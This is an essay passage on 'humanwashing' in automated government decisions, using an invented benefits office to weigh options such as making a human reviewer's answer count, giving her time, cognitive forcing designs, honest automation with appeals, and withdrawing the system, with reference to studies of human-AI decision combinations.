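A deployer that learns its review is a token can make the reviewer's answer count, give her the means to judge, tell people that software decides and offer them a real appeal, or withdraw the system. Whichever it picks, it should first stop assuring people that a member of staff considers every claim. It can correct its letters in a day, while the other repairs may take months.

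### Making the answer count

In the version of the invented benefits office where no program uses the reviewer's answers, a programmer could connect the field so that a yes adds its 5 points. The old answers are useful too. If 40 claims a day arrive with 55 to 59 points and she said yes to half of them, the office refused 20 people a day whom its rules were meant to pay. That is 5,000 people over 250 working days, and their names are in the records. The office should review those claims again, with more care than she had time for.

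Connecting the field does not help claimants who score below 55. The office could make the reviewer's yes worth 20 points, so that she could get anyone with 40 or more paid, or it could let her decide every claim. Either change would give claimants the human decision they were promised, but they would be better off only if she is right more often than the software when the two disagree.

The best general evidence on this is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the survey that Wilson and colleagues cite against humanwashing. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores spread) better than people alone, but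 0.23 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Two of the experiments used the same screen and an equally accurate AI, and had opposite results:

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
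| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to distrust the machine.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI that covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked small samples of their work. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Results varied so much between experiments that you can predict little about any particular office from the average.

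So the benefits office needs its own comparison. It could take 100 claims on which the reviewer and the software disagree and have experienced officials decide each one using all the documents. If she is right about 60 of them, letting her overrule the software would reduce mistakes. If she is right about 30, it would increase them, and the office should find out whether her judgement is poor or she just has too little time for each claim.

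### Giving the reviewer time

If the software sent the reviewer only the 40 claims whose outcome she can change, she would have 12 minutes for each instead of 28.8 seconds, at no extra cost. She could read the letter, open the medical file and phone the landlord. The extra time may also make her rely less on the software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts moved their estimates towards an AI's figure whether or not this improved their accuracy, and that the effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

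The drawback is that she would no longer see the software's confident mistakes. In the earlier example, it wrongly refused 50 people a day, and she would never review the 40 of them who had fewer than 55 points.

The office therefore has to send her a random sample of the other claims as well, and let her change the results. Suppose 300 claims a day score below 55. If she checks 20 of these along with the 40 borderline ones, she has 8 minutes for each claim. She would correct only two or three of the 40 hidden mistakes a day, but after 20 working days she would have checked 400 refusals and found about 53 wrong ones. From this the office could estimate that it makes between 30 and 50 such mistakes a day.

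She may also find out what the mistakes have in common. If many involve handwritten letters, the software should send her every claim with a handwritten letter. The band from 55 to 59 was never a good guide to which claims needed her, since it only reflects the 5 points that somebody chose for a yes. To find people the office pays by mistake, she would also need a sample of claims from above the cutoff.

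Giving all 1,000 claims 12 minutes would take 25 reviewers. That is the price of making the old assurance true.

### How to put the question

Many designers try to protect a reviewer's judgement by asking for it before showing her the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested measures of this kind in *To Trust or to Think*, calling them cognitive forcing because they make people think before accepting a suggestion. The measures reduced over-reliance on the AI more than simply explaining its recommendations did. But they mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, and people tended to like a design less when they did better with it.

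Later work is less encouraging about forcing measures. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that they also made people rely less on the AI when it was right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such measures did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

An experiment by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, helps explain why. They gave 150 people three criminal cases, with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence, and assessments from a supposed AI that was wrong about the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first. But the people who had judged first then had to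 confirm or change their verdict after seeing the assessment, and only 43.2% of them ended up with the right one. That was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had seen the assessment first.

Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 adopted the machine's wrong verdict. Another 32 gave the right one, so the other 32 must have settled on "medium", the only remaining option. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found that judging first improved people's first judgements but not their final ones.

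Asking the reviewer for her verdict before she sees the software's therefore does little good if she then revises it alone. The office should save her first verdict and, as Agudo and colleagues suggest, let a third party settle disagreements. If she and the software disagree on 8 of the 40 borderline claims, a second official who takes 12 minutes over each will need about an hour and a half a day.

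The office could also ask reviewers for written reasons whether they agree or disagree, so that agreeing is no longer the easy option. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) proposes that doctors document their agreement with an AI's recommendation before it enters the patient's record. A two-minute note would take a sixth of the benefits office's 12-minute review. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI after considering why its suggestion might be wrong, though they found the most effective measures frustrating. Somebody has to read the notes, because a bored reviewer can paste "I agree with the assessment" 40 times.

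A better interface can make reviewing more bearable without giving the reviews any more effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Each tutor read at least five student conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. After six weeks, most of the tutors found the task repetitive and doubted that their comments had any effect. They were largely right, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them change what students saw.

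In week 9 the researchers used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, the only time they did so. They also added five features to the tutors' screens. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery than before. But at the end the tutors still didn't know whether their comments mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design can't make up for a missing link between what overseers do and what the system does.

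The tutors also contradicted one another, because nobody had settled how the assistant should behave. The benefits office has the same problem until it decides what "real need" means. The study was small, the tutors had only about three weeks with the new screens, and it examined how the work felt rather than how many mistakes they caught.

### Consulting the reviewer more often

The office could go further and adopt the repeated exchange that Chiodo and colleagues prefer. The software might ask the reviewer whether a claimant's illness stops him working and, if it does, whether anyone else in the household earns. A record of the exchange would help explain a refusal to him, and the reviewer would have more chances to notice if the software had misread his letter.

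Asking the reviewer several questions instead of one makes it harder to say who caused the result, a trade-off that Chiodo and colleagues regard as unavoidable. An auditor can reverse a single yes or no and see what changes, but six yes-or-no questions have 64 possible combinations of answers. If the reviewer had answered the second question differently, the software might have asked others she never saw, and nobody knows how she would have answered them.

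If the office accepts that drawback, it should decide beforehand that it is responsible for the result and the reviewer is responsible for judging honestly. Otherwise it could blame her for any mistake whose source nobody can trace.

### Saying openly that software decides

Where the law allows software to decide claims, the office could instead end the pretence immediately by telling claimants that it does so and moving the reviewer to appeals. At 12 minutes each, she could hear 40 appeals a day, enough for about 12% of the 340 people the software would refuse daily.

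In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green objects that a right to human intervention after a decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many don't know they can ask for it or can't manage to, and a remedy may come slowly. A careful reviewer of the 40 borderline claims could correct 10 of the 50 wrong refusals before anybody went without money. For appeals to correct as many, at least one in five of the people wrongly refused would have to appeal, even if every appeal succeeded. In the lawsuit over nH Predict, the patients' side said that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

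For an appeal to be real, the office should tell claimants which facts the software used and let them correct those facts by phone. Whoever hears the appeal needs the time and power to reverse the result, and no reason to defend the score. The office should also keep checking a random sample of refusals, because people too ill to appeal may need the money most.

### Withdrawing the system

Green argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it often, they should improve it, or stop using it if they can't. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate they became. For other uses, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can make most decisions that follow a fixed rule. If a decision needs discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, people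 should make it alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and software should help only where tests show that it improves their decisions.

A benefits claim contains both kinds of decision, so the office could withdraw the score, keep the automatic income check and leave the question of "real need" to people. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 survey by Vaccaro and colleagues divided a task in advance like this, and their gain was too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 update, experiments that divided the work had better results, though other features of those experiments may explain this.

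The objection to withdrawing the system is that people have to wait. If 400 claims a day depend on need and each takes 12 minutes, the office needs ten officials. With five, it would fall behind by 200 claims a day, and 4,000 people would be waiting after 20 working days. Someone about to lose a flat may be better off with a doubtful decision today than a careful one in two months. Withdrawal is much easier to justify when a system takes money away, as Michigan's fraud program did, because people keep what they have while the agency rebuilds the system.

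### Is honest automation better than a token human?

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic makes a good case for automation, although she writes about weapons. She sees no moral reason to require a human where a system works as well or better without one. If the information is equally good, she doubts that it matters whether an operator picks out one target or marks an area and defines the targets within it. She also fears that "pretend human control" distracts from other remedies, including not using AI at all.

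Her other worry is that testing can wear away real control. She imagines testers who distrust a targeting system whenever a target stands next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the misleading detail, and the testers then rightly follow the system. Each such change may improve accuracy, but together they train operators to agree. An office could do the same to a reviewer by repeatedly redesigning her screen until she overrides less often.

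A defender of the token human can reply that few reviews are completely empty, and that even a flawed one may help. A reviewer who reads letters may notice that the software keeps refusing people from the same hostel, and tell somebody. Once the office abolishes her job, nobody is in a position to notice. Honesty about a bad system doesn't make it good, and a claimant whom software openly refuses still hasn't had a person understand his case.

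The balance between these considerations depends partly on how many people appeal. Suppose the reviewer corrects 10 of the 50 wrong refusals, and the office tells the other 40 people that a member of staff considered their claims. Five of them appeal and win, so 15 people get their money. If the office drops the reviewer and admits that software decided, the total is the same if 15 of the 50 appeal and win. But if the reviewer's answers go into a field that nobody reads, she corrects no refusals, and honest automation is better if it leads to even one more successful appeal than the token review does.

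The office could also keep the reviewer and be honest about how little she can do. If 30% of the remaining 40 appealed and won, as in the honest version, 12 more people would get their money, for a total of 22. So honest automation is better than an empty review, but a deployer whose reviewer does some good can keep her and correct what its letters say about the review.

Green rejects simply removing the human, and would make institutions prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would have to run experiments, first with members of the public and then with staff like its own, and show in a written report that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, and the agency would keep monitoring afterwards. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, suggests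 what such experiments should measure, including people's judgements without the AI for comparison, the time they take, how often they correct the machine and how serious the remaining errors are.

Producing evidence that staff can oversee a system is expensive, and a small council may not be able to run experiments. Requiring it could also delay software that would make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces, who never had to pass such a test. But a deployer that promises human review should be able to show that the review works. Green adds that leaders who install a flawed system without this evidence shouldn't be allowed to blame the staff when oversight fails.
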